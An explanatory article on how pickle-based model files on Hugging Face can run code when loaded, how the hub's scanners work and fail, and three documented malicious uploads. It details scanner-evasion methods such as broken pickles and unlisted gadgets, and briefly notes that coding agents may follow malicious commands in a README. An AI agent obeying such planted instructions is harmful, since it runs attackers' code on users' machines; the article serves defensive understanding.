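# Malware in shared model files and what model-hub scanners catch

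## How loading a shared model can run code

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download machine-learning models. Hugging Face runs the largest one. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian et al., 2025) counted 996,939 model repositories there in August 2024, and *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) reported more than 1.8 million models the following year. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so engineers commonly start with one that somebody else has trained and either use it as is or train it a little further on their own data.

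A downloaded model is mostly data, but one widely used file format, pickle, also stores a small program. Opening the file runs that program on the user's machine, and whoever made the file chose what it does. Security researchers call the attacker's code the payload. According to Kellas and colleagues, payloads found on Hugging Face include code that records details of the victim's system, code that steals credentials, and reverse shells, which give the attacker a command line on that system.

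### What a model repository contains

A model repository is a folder of files with a recorded history of changes, usually devoted to one model. The weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced, take up nearly all of the space. They are stored in one or more files with endings such as .bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt, .pkl, .h5, .onnx or .safetensors. Several formats can share one ending, so Casey and colleagues identified formats from a file's contents, mostly its opening bytes.

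The weights come with several smaller files. A configuration file, usually short JSON text, records the model's architecture, including its class and the number and width of its layers. A language model also needs tokenizer files, which hold the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model takes as input. A model meant for conversation also has a chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the single piece of text the model expects. A README file describes the model and often includes commands for installing and running it.

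Some repositories also hold Python files. When the standard libraries have no class for a new architecture, an author may ship the missing code, usually called custom code, with the model. Some authors publish in GGUF, a format for running language models locally that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file.

Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, a format often used to store weights. A cautious user who worries only about the Python files might miss this danger, because weights are supposed to be just numbers.

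### The pickle machine

Serialization means writing a program's objects to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding them from it. Pickle is the serialization format built into Python, the language used for most machine-learning work. Writing an object in this format is called pickling, and rebuilding it is called unpickling. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Many other formats, such as JSON, describe the data and leave the reading program to rebuild it.

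This interpreter is the "pickle machine" described in the comments of Python's pickletools module, which serve as the reference for the format. Each instruction is an opcode. The machine keeps objects on a stack, where opcodes add and remove them from the top, and in a memo, a numbered store for objects that later opcodes will use. It executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

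Numbers, strings, lists and other basic types have opcodes of their own. For everything else the format needs a general method, since its designers could not foresee every class that programmers would invent. The method has two steps:

1. GLOBAL imports a callable, that is, a Python function or class that other code can call. Two strings follow the opcode in the file, the name of a module and the name of something inside it. The machine imports the module if necessary, looks up the name and pushes what it finds onto the stack. A newer opcode, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same with two strings that are already on the stack.
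2. REDUCE calls it. The machine takes a tuple of arguments and the callable beneath it off the stack, calls the one with the other, and pushes the result back. That result becomes part of the object under construction, or is the whole of it.

The name REDUCE comes from `__reduce__`, a method that specifies how to rebuild an object. Python runs the method when it saves the object. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the method normally returns two to six items. The first is a callable that creates the initial version of the object, and the second is a tuple of arguments for that callable. The optional items are the object's state, list items to append, key-value pairs to store, and a function for restoring the state in a custom way. Kellas and colleagues give an example from a made-up machine-learning library, where the `__reduce__` method of a tensor (an array of numbers) returns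 a function for reading weights from disk and the name of the file to read. When the tensor is loaded, Python rebuilds it by calling that function with that filename.

Python writes only the function's name into the file. The code stays in the library, so whoever loads the file must have that library installed.

### A harmless example, worked by hand

An OrderedDict is a standard Python dictionary type that keeps its entries in order. It makes a good example because real model files use it. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library, collects a model's weights in an OrderedDict called the state dict.

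Take an OrderedDict with one entry, the key "layers" with the value 12. Its `__reduce__` returns the OrderedDict class, an empty tuple of arguments, nothing for the state or the list items, and the one key-value pair. In version 2 of the format, the opcodes that rebuild it are these:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes the format version | empty |
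| GLOBAL "collections OrderedDict" | Imports the module `collections` and pushes the class | the class OrderedDict |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty tuple of arguments | the class OrderedDict, |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with no arguments | an empty OrderedDict |
| BINUNICODE "layers" | Pushes the key | an empty OrderedDict, "layers" |
| BININT1 12 | Pushes the value | an empty OrderedDict, "layers", 12 |
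| SETITEM | Stores the value under the key | an OrderedDict in which "layers" is 12 |
| STOP | Takes the object off and returns it | empty |

Python's ordinary pickler would also write a few opcodes that copy objects into the memo. The table omits them because they do not change the stack. In pickle protocol 4 and later, two string opcodes and a STACK_GLOBAL replace the GLOBAL line.

A real state dict has tensors where this one has the number 12, and PyTorch rebuilds each tensor by calling one of its own functions, again through GLOBAL and REDUCE. A tool that rejected every pickle containing these opcodes would therefore reject practically every PyTorch model. A scanner needs to check which callable the file imports and what arguments it passes.

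### Why the format can call anything

In the REDUCE step, the machine calls whatever is on the stack, even if it isn't a container for data, and GLOBAL can put anything there that Python can import. If the two strings name a function that passes commands to the operating system, the machine imports that function and calls it with an argument from the file. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a command that prints a greeting. The machine is working as designed, with no memory corruption or malformed input. The attacker doesn't need an object with a malicious `__reduce__` either, because the file records only the callable and its arguments, which anyone can write directly.

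A pickle cannot carry a function's code, but this offers little protection. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle can carry source code as text, which some of Python's built-in functions can execute. The pickle machine also lacks loops and conditions, but this does not limit the payload, which runs outside it in ordinary Python. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) adds that GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE. Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, so a file can trigger code just by importing the right module.

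Opcodes other than GLOBAL and REDUCE can also run code. INST and OBJ, from the oldest versions of the format, create instances of a class and can call the class with arguments from the stack. NEWOBJ calls a class's method for making new objects, and BUILD can call a method that restores an object's state. Python supports old opcodes indefinitely to keep old files readable, so a defender has to account for all of them.

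Slaviero (2011) pointed out in *Sour Pickles*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, that an attacker can add instructions to an existing pickle and still have it return the original object. The model then loads and works as usual, so the victim may notice nothing. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on a model from an official PyTorch tutorial. Loading the altered file listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The firm noted that injected code could also change the model itself, and do so only at certain times of day or on certain machines.

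Defenders can judge a callable using a denylist, which blocks the callables it lists and allows all others, or an allowlist, which allows only the callables it lists. A scanner, a tool that inspects a model file and labels it safe, suspicious or unsafe, typically relies on a denylist. Attackers can get past a denylist with an unlisted gadget, a callable in an ordinary library that they can misuse to run a payload. Python has a very large number of libraries, and when the list omits a gadget, the scanner misses malicious files that use it. Such a miss is called a false negative, while a harmless file that the scanner flags is a false positive.

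A restricted loader refuses any callable that is not on its allowlist. Programmers can write one in Python by replacing the function that looks up names for GLOBAL. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, has been the default since version 2.6. The comments in PyTorch's *weights only unpickler* list OrderedDict and the tensor-rebuilding functions among the things it permits. It would load the file in the table above. A restricted loader also rejects models from honest authors if they need a callable missing from the allowlist.

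### An old warning and a new use

Python's developers knew about the danger two decades before most machine learning users heard of it. In 2001, Jeremy Hylton wrote in a Python bug tracker thread, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, that as far as he could tell, the original requirements for pickle did not include loading files securely from untrusted sources. The Python 2.2 manual, in section *3.14.6 Security*, advised programmers never to unpickle a string of dubious origin.

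As a safeguard, the unpickler in that version checked whether a programmer had marked a function as safe before calling it. In January 2003 Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), told other developers in *new features for 2.3?* that he "didn't write pickling with safety in mind" and wanted such features gone. He suggested that some of the holes might be impossible to close without redesigning pickle. Later that month van Rossum and Peters (2003) replaced the checks with a warning in *PEP 307*, the design document for the next version. Nobody had done the audit needed to justify trusting the checks, and bugs made them easy to bypass. The two thought it better for people to know that a format was insecure than to rely on one that nobody had examined.

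Execution on loading is a deliberate design decision with documented reasons, so no "fix" in the usual sense was going to remove it. Despite the official warnings, Slaviero had met developers who did not know of the problem, and others who did not believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles. Published attacks were still mostly toy examples in 2011, and his paper, which came with working tools, did much to publicise the danger. Kellas and colleagues date public awareness from that year, though the official warnings are a decade older.

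Machine learning researchers adopted pickle because it was convenient. According to Trail of Bits, it comes with Python, handles custom objects, lets researchers stop training and resume later, and makes the finished model portable. These are good reasons for a researcher to use it when saving work to their own disk, where the security warning hardly applies. The warning began to matter when people started using the same files to share models with strangers.

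PyTorch did the most to spread the practice of saving models with pickle, since its standard save function uses it. From version 1.6 onward, the function writes a ZIP archive by default. The archive contains a pickle file called `data.pkl` and normally a folder called `data`, which holds the raw numbers in separate files. The pickle holds the model's structure, including the names and shapes of the tensors, and refers to the number files. The part that can run code may therefore be tiny in a model of many gigabytes, and a user who sees only a .bin or .pt file has no sign that it is there.

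Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. Two days later, the maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. Trail of Bits thought this was insufficient and recommended formats that only describe data. In 2022, Hugging Face released one such format, safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout.

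### Four routes from a download to harm

Pickle is the best-documented way for a downloaded model to run code, but a repository can contain others. The methods require different actions from the user, so different defences can help against them.

Some model files can run a malicious payload as soon as the user, or a library acting for them, calls a loading function, with no further consent. Pickle is the main case, along with joblib and dill, two Python tools that build on it. The risk in other formats is less clear. Kellas and colleagues say TorchScript and HDF5 permit executable metadata or callbacks. Casey and colleagues also list ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries, as vulnerable, whereas Trail of Bits had recommended it as an alternative to pickle. Kellas and colleagues say an attacker could abuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, but that nobody had observed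 a real attack. This middle view seems the fairest, since a format can avoid pickle and still have features an attacker can abuse.

A model repository can contain malicious Python files. The user has to agree before they run, normally by setting `trust_remote_code`, which lets a library run the repository's custom code. The code can then do anything that a program on the user's account can do. Storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the payload is in another file.

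A repository can include **a malicious script that the user runs**, such as an installer, launcher or notebook, and its README can tell people to start there. The risk is the same as running any program from a stranger, and the model may be there only to attract users. A restricted loader cannot help, because the script does its harm before the user loads the weights, or even if they never load them.

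A README can persuade a reader to paste a malicious command into a terminal, perhaps by presenting it as a fix for an installation error. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands, also read documentation and may follow its instructions. A scanner that looks for forbidden callables in pickle files can't detect this, because the repository may contain only an instruction to download a malicious program from somewhere else.

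## What the hub's scanners check and what users are shown

Hugging Face still accepts pickle files. In a post about its work with the security firm Wiz, the company said this burdens its engineering and security teams, but that it wants people to be able to use the tools they choose. It tries to reduce the risk with documentation, automated scanning, warning labels and the safetensors format. Someone who wants a model that exists only as a pickle therefore depends a good deal on the scan results shown beside the file.

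Those results come from five scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists two general malware scanners, ClamAV and VirusTotal, and three that specialise in models: Picklescan, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner. Most public information about them comes from Hugging Face and the scanner makers. Protect AI and JFrog sell security products built around their scanners, so their descriptions are partly advertising.

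### The two malware scanners

Hugging Face has scanned uploaded model files for unsafe code since November 2021, according to *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models*, an article on the technology site ShiftDelete. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub runs ClamAV on every file in a repository, and each commit, or saved set of changes, triggers a scan. ClamAV is a free, open-source antivirus program from Cisco that compares files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. After the scan, a file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge.

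For years, ClamAV scanning did little against pickle payloads. Hugging Face still says in its pickle documentation that ClamAV does not cover them, but that statement is out of date. When the hub had nearly 1.9 million models, Cisco announced that an updated ClamAV could detect deserialization risks in .pt and .pkl files, and that its own team would scan every public file on the hub. It is less clear how much the update catches. Pradhan and colleagues report that the hub showed a benign ClamAV result for a pickle that openly calls an operating-system command. The file was on the hub before Cisco's announcement, so the result may predate the update.

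VirusTotal, which joined the hub's scanners in October 2025, collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines. xcid and bquintero (2025) wrote in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal would continuously scan every public repository, but the process they describe is a lookup. When someone opens a repository or file page, the hub compares each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file, the hub shows whether it was clean or malicious. VirusTotal (2025) adds that an unsafe result links to its full public report.

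Hugging Face sends only the file's hash, so the contents stay private. However, changing one byte of a file changes its hash. The lookup can recognise malware that has already circulated elsewhere, but not a newly written payload.

### The three model scanners

**Picklescan** performs what Hugging Face calls the pickle import scan, which was in place by 2022. JFrog (2025) says Hugging Face developed the tool with Microsoft. It runs whenever someone uploads a `pytorch_model.bin` or another pickled file. It reads the opcodes without executing them, extracts the names of the file's imports, and compares these with lists of safe and unsafe imports. The tool's page on PyPI, Python's public package index, is titled *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* and shows the output for a demonstration model. Picklescan finds `data.pkl` inside the PyTorch archive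 and reports that this file imports `eval`, a built-in Python function that executes text as code.

The hub shows a file's imports beside it and highlights suspicious ones. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that red then marked imports such as `eval` and `exec`, while yellow, orange or grey marked those less likely to be malicious, including one of PyTorch's own tensor-rebuilding functions. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, note that the other scanners show only a verdict on the hub. Hugging Face describes its lists as best-effort, says it does not actively audit Python packages, and leaves the final check to the user.

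**Guardian**, Protect AI's scanner, joined the hub's scanners in October 2024. It checks files in public repositories against a catalogue of threats for pickle, joblib, Keras (a library for building neural networks), TensorFlow and llamafile. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, it also unpacks nested and compressed archives. Protect AI treats any ability to execute code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because an attacker can disguise a payload as ordinary code. The hub shows "No issue", "Suspicious" or "Unsafe", and Protect AI publishes fuller reports in a database called Insights DB. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI names Guardian as the scanner, although some research papers say the hub uses ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner.

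Hugging Face added **JFrog's scanner** in March 2025. Its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says the aim is to reduce false positives, since code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog says the scanner reads configuration files as well as models, in formats including pickle, TensorFlow, GGUF and ONNX. When the scanner finds code, it extracts and decompiles the code, converts it to a standard form, and examines what each call does.

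JFrog's example is `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. In the harmless model JFrog examined, it fetched the `forward` method of an image-recognition class, which runs the network. A scanner that checks only names gives both uses the same label. JFrog says that more than 96% of the models marked unsafe by pickle scanning were false positives. JFrog had a product to promote, but Ohayon and colleagues give a similar figure, about 98%.

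Guardian's rule is easier to apply consistently and doesn't depend on understanding an attacker's code. JFrog's method could give users more useful warnings if its analysis interprets the code correctly.

These tools mainly check model files. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, ran ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom code. The tools reported nothing in the Python code that could run during loading. Users can therefore infer little about a repository's Python files from a clean scan of its weights.

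### From upload to badge

When someone pushes a new `pytorch_model.bin` to a public repository, Hugging Face automatically runs ClamAV and Picklescan on it, and Guardian and JFrog return their own results. Hugging Face says a malware scan can take a few minutes. VirusTotal's result arrives when a visitor opens the page. If any file in the repository is found unsafe, a message warns visitors. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again.

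The hub also combines the scanners' results into one final label. To see how, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded test files with Hugging Face's permission for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Some were harmless Keras models, with or without a Lambda layer, a component that can hold arbitrary Python code. Others exploited flaws that the researchers had found in Keras and in skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library. These flaws had been public for several weeks. The researchers did not test the VirusTotal scanner.

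| Test file | Picklescan | ClamAV | Guardian | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle with a .skops ending | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras file, first flaw | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras file, second flaw | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Queued | none |
| Harmless Keras file with a Lambda layer | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
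| Harmless Keras file without one | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Malicious skops file | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | not a model | Safe |

The final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives. This rule helped with the first Keras flaw, which only Guardian caught. It also gave a file with a harmless Lambda layer an "Unsafe" label because of an error by JFrog's scanner, which is supposed to avoid such mistakes.

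The last row is the most worrying because the file got a "Safe" label even though no scanner on the hub supported its format, skops, which Hugging Face itself introduced as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Digregorio and colleagues argue that Guardian should have reported that it could not handle the format. A "Safe" label may mean either that several scanners examined a file and found nothing or that none of them could read it.

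An unsafe label warns people but does not stop the download. Hugging Face's documentation describes messages and badges, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls the warning "a little tag". Picklescan's developer instructions include a command for downloading the demonstration model that the tool flags. The scanner companies offer blocking in their own products. Protect AI offers businesses a version of Guardian that keeps models that fail its scan out of their systems, and JFrog sells a proxy that blocks downloads of high-risk models.

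The warning also appears on a web page, which many users may never open. A programmer can load a model by putting its name in a line of Python. Ohayon and colleagues point out that some software fetches models from a remote repository without notifying the user.

Some files have no scan result. According to Hugging Face, a missing malware badge can mean that the scan is pending, still running, or failed. The second malicious Keras file in the table stayed in JFrog's queue, so the hub never computed a final label, and uploading the file again made no difference. When Guardian launched, mcpotato and sean-pai warned in *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI* that the scanner would need time to work through more than a million existing repositories. For *DITTO* (2026), a study of a new pickle scanner, researchers were still able to collect 685 pickle models that had no valid scan result on the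 hub.

In *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user pointed out that ClamAV cannot scan files above 2 GB, a size that many models exceed, and asked how the hub deals with them. Hugging Face's malware-scanning page lists no size limit and includes no explanation of what happens to such files, so an "ok" badge on a very large file deserves some caution.

### Reading a file or running it

Picklescan is a static scanner, meaning it inspects a file without running it. A static import scan of the OrderedDict example in the previous section would list one import, `collections OrderedDict`. This is quick and cannot set off the payload, but a list of imports shows only which functions a file uses, not how it uses them. Ohayon and colleagues again give `getattr` as an example, because the popular Transformers library automatically saves a file, `training_args.bin`, that uses it. JFrog also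 uses static analysis but examines the code in more depth.

A dynamic scanner loads the model, preferably in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and records what happens. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner built by Casey and colleagues. It monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and raises an alert when loading a model starts another program, opens a network socket, connects to another machine or changes a file's permissions. An attacker may find an unlisted gadget, but starting a program still requires a system call.

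ModelTracer does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious, so it misses payloads that do only that. A payload that acts only at certain times or on certain machines could also stay inactive in the sandbox. Pradhan and colleagues add that dynamic scanning needs more computing power than static scanning, which matters to a hub with millions of models. Digregorio and colleagues nevertheless suggest that hubs could use behavioural analysis to go beyond static checks. It would make most sense for files that a static scan cannot classify as safe or malicious.

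### Who judges an unlisted import

A scanner needs a rule for imports its makers never considered. *DITTO* sorts three tools by that rule. ModelScan uses a denylist, so an unlisted import passes. Fickling, a pickle analysis tool from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, so it flags an unlisted import. Picklescan is a hybrid with a list of safe imports and a list of dangerous ones. It marks anything on neither list as suspicious and leaves the decision to the user. Kellas and colleagues classify Picklescan as a denylist tool, which fits its "dangerous" verdicts but leaves out the "suspicious" category.

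The hybrid is a sensible design because it at least tells users that an unlisted gadget is unfamiliar, whereas a denylist would silently pass it. It also avoids treating every file that uses an unusual library as malicious. In one of *DITTO*'s tests, malicious files reached an operating-system command indirectly. Picklescan did not trace the call to the command, but it flagged the files because they contained an import it did not recognise.

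*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a study of ways past pickle scanners, argues that users who keep seeing warnings on harmless models will stop reading them. JFrog makes the same complaint about the "suspicious" label, which it found on more than 28,000 models, including widely used ones. Users who do read the list face a hard task because many gadgets have ordinary-looking names.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem using `flair/ner-english-fast`, a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in English text and has had more than a million downloads. The model needs callables that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks, so the flair library turns that loader off. The user then has to rely on the scanners, and Picklescan highlights several of the model's imports as suspicious.

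Kellas and colleagues established that the model is harmless by reviewing its operations by hand, then reading the flair library's source code to check that those operations were expected. Few of the people behind those million downloads probably did the same. The objection seems right for an individual user, because a warning is of little use to someone who has no practical way to resolve it. The import list is more useful to a company's security team, which can investigate a model once on behalf of everyone who works there.

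Hugging Face's pickle documentation also proposes handling unfamiliar imports with a text file that lists the permitted ones. The list could include patterns that allow a whole library at once, and the hub would flag any model that imported anything else. Someone would still have to decide which imports to permit, but users would no longer have to make that judgement each time they downloaded a model.

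### What other hubs do

Hugging Face does more scanning than its competitors. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented protections of five platforms as of October 2025:

| Platform | Repositories | Who can publish | Documented malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | Anyone | Several scanners on every upload | Badges and page warnings |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | Anyone | None | None |
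| ModelScope | 68,736 | Anyone | None | A warning about custom code, after the download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | Contributors whose changes pass review | None | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | Anyone | None | A prompt before trusting a repository |

The entry for OpenCSG may be incomplete. Pradhan and colleagues say it uses Gentel, a closed-source scanner. OpenCSG may have added Gentel after October 2025, or may have already been using it without documenting it. Either way, outsiders have little basis for judging what Gentel catches.

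OpenMMLab has the strictest admission rule, since its maintainers review every contribution. This is manageable with 16 repositories, but Hugging Face receives thousands of new models a day. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms who they are but does not mean that anyone has audited their models.

Unlike the other hubs, PyTorch Hub does not host models. It downloads a repository from GitHub and runs the Python file that loads the model. The PyTorch team reviews submissions to its official list, but Digregorio and colleagues note that the loading function accepts any public repository. A prompt asks users whether they trust the repository, but it shows them no scan result.

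Digregorio and colleagues also looked at Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub and found no documented scanning of uploaded models. Kaggle relies mainly on isolating its cloud notebooks, where users can run code without installing it on their own machines. This limits the damage if a malicious model runs inside a notebook, but it doesn't protect someone who downloads the model and loads it on a laptop.

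## Malicious uploads found on Hugging Face, case by case

People have uploaded malicious repositories to Hugging Face despite its scanners. Security firms have described three cases in enough detail to follow them from discovery to removal. Two involved pickle files that connected the victim's machine to an attacker's, and the third was a fake OpenAI release that relied on a script.

### JFrog's reverse shells, 2024

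JFrog was checking models on Hugging Face a year before the hub adopted its scanner. Its system examined every new upload several times a day. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful payloads, a count it said excluded false positives. About 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (February 2024).

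JFrog looked most closely at `baller423/goober2`, a repository from a new user. The pickle inside its PyTorch model file contained a reverse shell. JFrog extracted the code with Fickling and found one version for Windows and another for other systems. Both connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled it a command line on the victim's machine.

The victim only had to load the model, because PyTorch had not yet made its restricted loader the default. The attacker could then have read private files or looked for a way into an employer's network.

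JFrog does not say how many times `goober2` was downloaded or how the hub's scanners labelled it. The repository was gone by the time JFrog published, but JFrog does not say whether the owner or Hugging Face deleted it.

Soon afterwards JFrog found the same payload in other models, with different addresses. One of them, `star23/baller13`, was still on the hub when JFrog wrote, and its code connected to a machine in a data centre. The model's page warned people not to download it. Hugging Face blocked another model from the same account, `star23/baller8`, after several reports from users that it was dangerous. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users were victims, but they could instead have noticed the payload by inspecting the file or reading the list of imports beside it.

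Several clues suggest that researchers made these models. The address in `goober2` belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that many of the other flagged models seemed to come from the same network. `baller13` also carried a warning, which a criminal would be unlikely to add. JFrog thought the uploaders might be researchers or AI practitioners, but still criticised them because security researchers are supposed to avoid publishing working exploits, and this one connected to a real address.

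To watch the attacker at work, JFrog also set up a honeypot, a decoy computer isolated from any sensitive network and filled with fake secrets and software that data scientists use. The decoy connected to the attacker's server for a day but received no commands. The attacker might have recognised the decoy, or might have been a researcher who only wanted to see whether anyone would connect, so the result is weak evidence either way.

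JFrog said that about 100 models contained real, harmful payloads, but later in the same post it wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the hub were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run. One of its examples only opened the calculator on a Mac. The post doesn't count hostile uploads separately, so the safest reading is that about 100 models contained code that did not belong in a model and would run on the user's machine, and that an unknown share of them came from attackers.

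### nullifAI, 2025

The next case exposed a fault in Picklescan. ReversingLabs, which sells tools for finding malware in software packages, found two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked unsafe. It called the technique "nullifAI". One repository was `glockr1/ballr7`, and the other, from the user `who-r-u0000`, was named with a long string of zeros.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots of the repositories that these models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. One screenshot showed a model that the hub's scans had cleared. The article also noted that "ballr7" closely resembles the names in JFrog's report. The same person may have made both sets of models, or somebody may have copied the name along with the idea.

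Each repository contained PyTorch model files compressed with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. The pickle inside began with a reverse shell that checked the operating system and connected to a fixed address. The opcode sequence broke off shortly after the payload, so the pickle machine would fail before it finished building an object.

ReversingLabs thought Picklescan probably missed the files because they were packed as 7z archives. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives either, so anyone who tried to load the model the usual way would have received an error, and the payload would not have run. A user would have had to unpack the archive and then load the pickle inside it. ReversingLabs describes nothing in the repositories that would have persuaded anyone to do this, and the models did not imitate a popular one.

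The two uploads are less dangerous than the word "malware" suggests. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who analysed them, thought they looked more like a proof of concept for a new attack than an attack in progress. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* also reported this. Zanki still considered the method a real threat to developers.

The broken pickle mattered more than the packing. To study it separately, ReversingLabs made a valid pickle that created a small text file when loaded. Picklescan reported this pickle as dangerous. When the researchers added one misplaced opcode just before the end, Picklescan stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. Loading the damaged pickle also ended in an error, but only after creating the text file.

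The two programs produced different results because Picklescan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, while the pickle machine executes each opcode as it reaches it. An error near the end therefore cannot undo what the earlier opcodes did. If the OrderedDict example from the first section had a fault in its last row, Python would already have imported the class and called it by the time it reached the fault.

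An attacker who only wants to run code does not need a working model. The victim sees an error message and may assume the download failed or the author made a mistake. A scanner therefore has to report what it found before the point where the file breaks, or at least treat a file it cannot read as suspicious.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and the hub's security team removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken pickles. ReversingLabs mentioned this fix when it published its findings but gave no exact date for it. CNCF's *nullifAI*, a catalogue entry from an open-source software foundation, dates the discovery to February, which must be the month of publication.

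ReversingLabs does not mention any change to how Picklescan handles 7z archives. Hugging Face already used Guardian, which can unpack compressed archives, but Guardian may not yet have reached these two repositories in its backlog of older ones. ReversingLabs does not say which scanners had examined them or how many times they were downloaded.

Hugging Face acted within 24 hours of being told about the models, but its own checks had not led it to them in the previous eight months. ReversingLabs found them with a rule that picked out serialized data able to start programs, run commands or use the network. The company acknowledges that this behaviour is not always malicious. It recommends that model authors document any such actions and keep the code for them out of the weights, which would make a hidden payload easier to recognise.

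### The fake Privacy Filter, 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious copy on Hugging Face named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation.

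The attackers made one important change to the README, adding instructions to download the whole repository and run a file from it, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Users who followed these instructions ran the attackers' code directly, so the attackers did not need to hide anything in a pickle.

To look legitimate at a glance, the loader script defined a dummy model, created an artificial dataset and printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the download's integrity. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command failed on Linux and macOS, and the script suppressed the error so that users would not notice.

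On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt. The script excluded the next download from Microsoft Defender's checks and started it through a temporary task with a name similar to Microsoft Edge's updater. That download was the malware itself, an infostealer, which collects passwords and other private data and sends them to the attacker.

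The infostealer took screenshots and copied saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, and file-transfer program settings. Before doing any of this, it looked for signs that a researcher was studying it in a virtual machine and tried to turn off two Windows features that security software uses to observe programs.

The attackers did not set the infostealer to restart after a reboot, but by then it would already have stolen the data they wanted. HiddenLayer advised victims to disconnect the computer and reinstall its system instead of trying to clean it. It also told them to replace every credential stored there, even for accounts whose passwords the browser had not saved, since a stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login step.

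The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. That works out at nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Its evidence for the likes is strong:

| Pattern of the account name | Accounts that liked the repository |
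|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads. Attackers with hundreds of fake accounts could probably also have downloaded the files repeatedly with a script, so it is reasonable to suspect that the count was inflated, but the number of real people among the 244,000 is unknown. The high ranking on the trending list may have attracted some of them.

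The campaign had started by 24 April, when a user called `anthfu` uploaded six repositories. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed this user. The repositories' names referred to well-known language models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and they contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same web address. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attackers' servers had distributed malware linked to a fake package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It thought the campaigns might belong to a wider effort against open-source software.

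The Privacy Filter copy was still on the trending list when HiddenLayer published its warning on the afternoon of 7 May. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it, and HiddenLayer had updated its post to say so by early the next morning. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that Hugging Face had disabled access.

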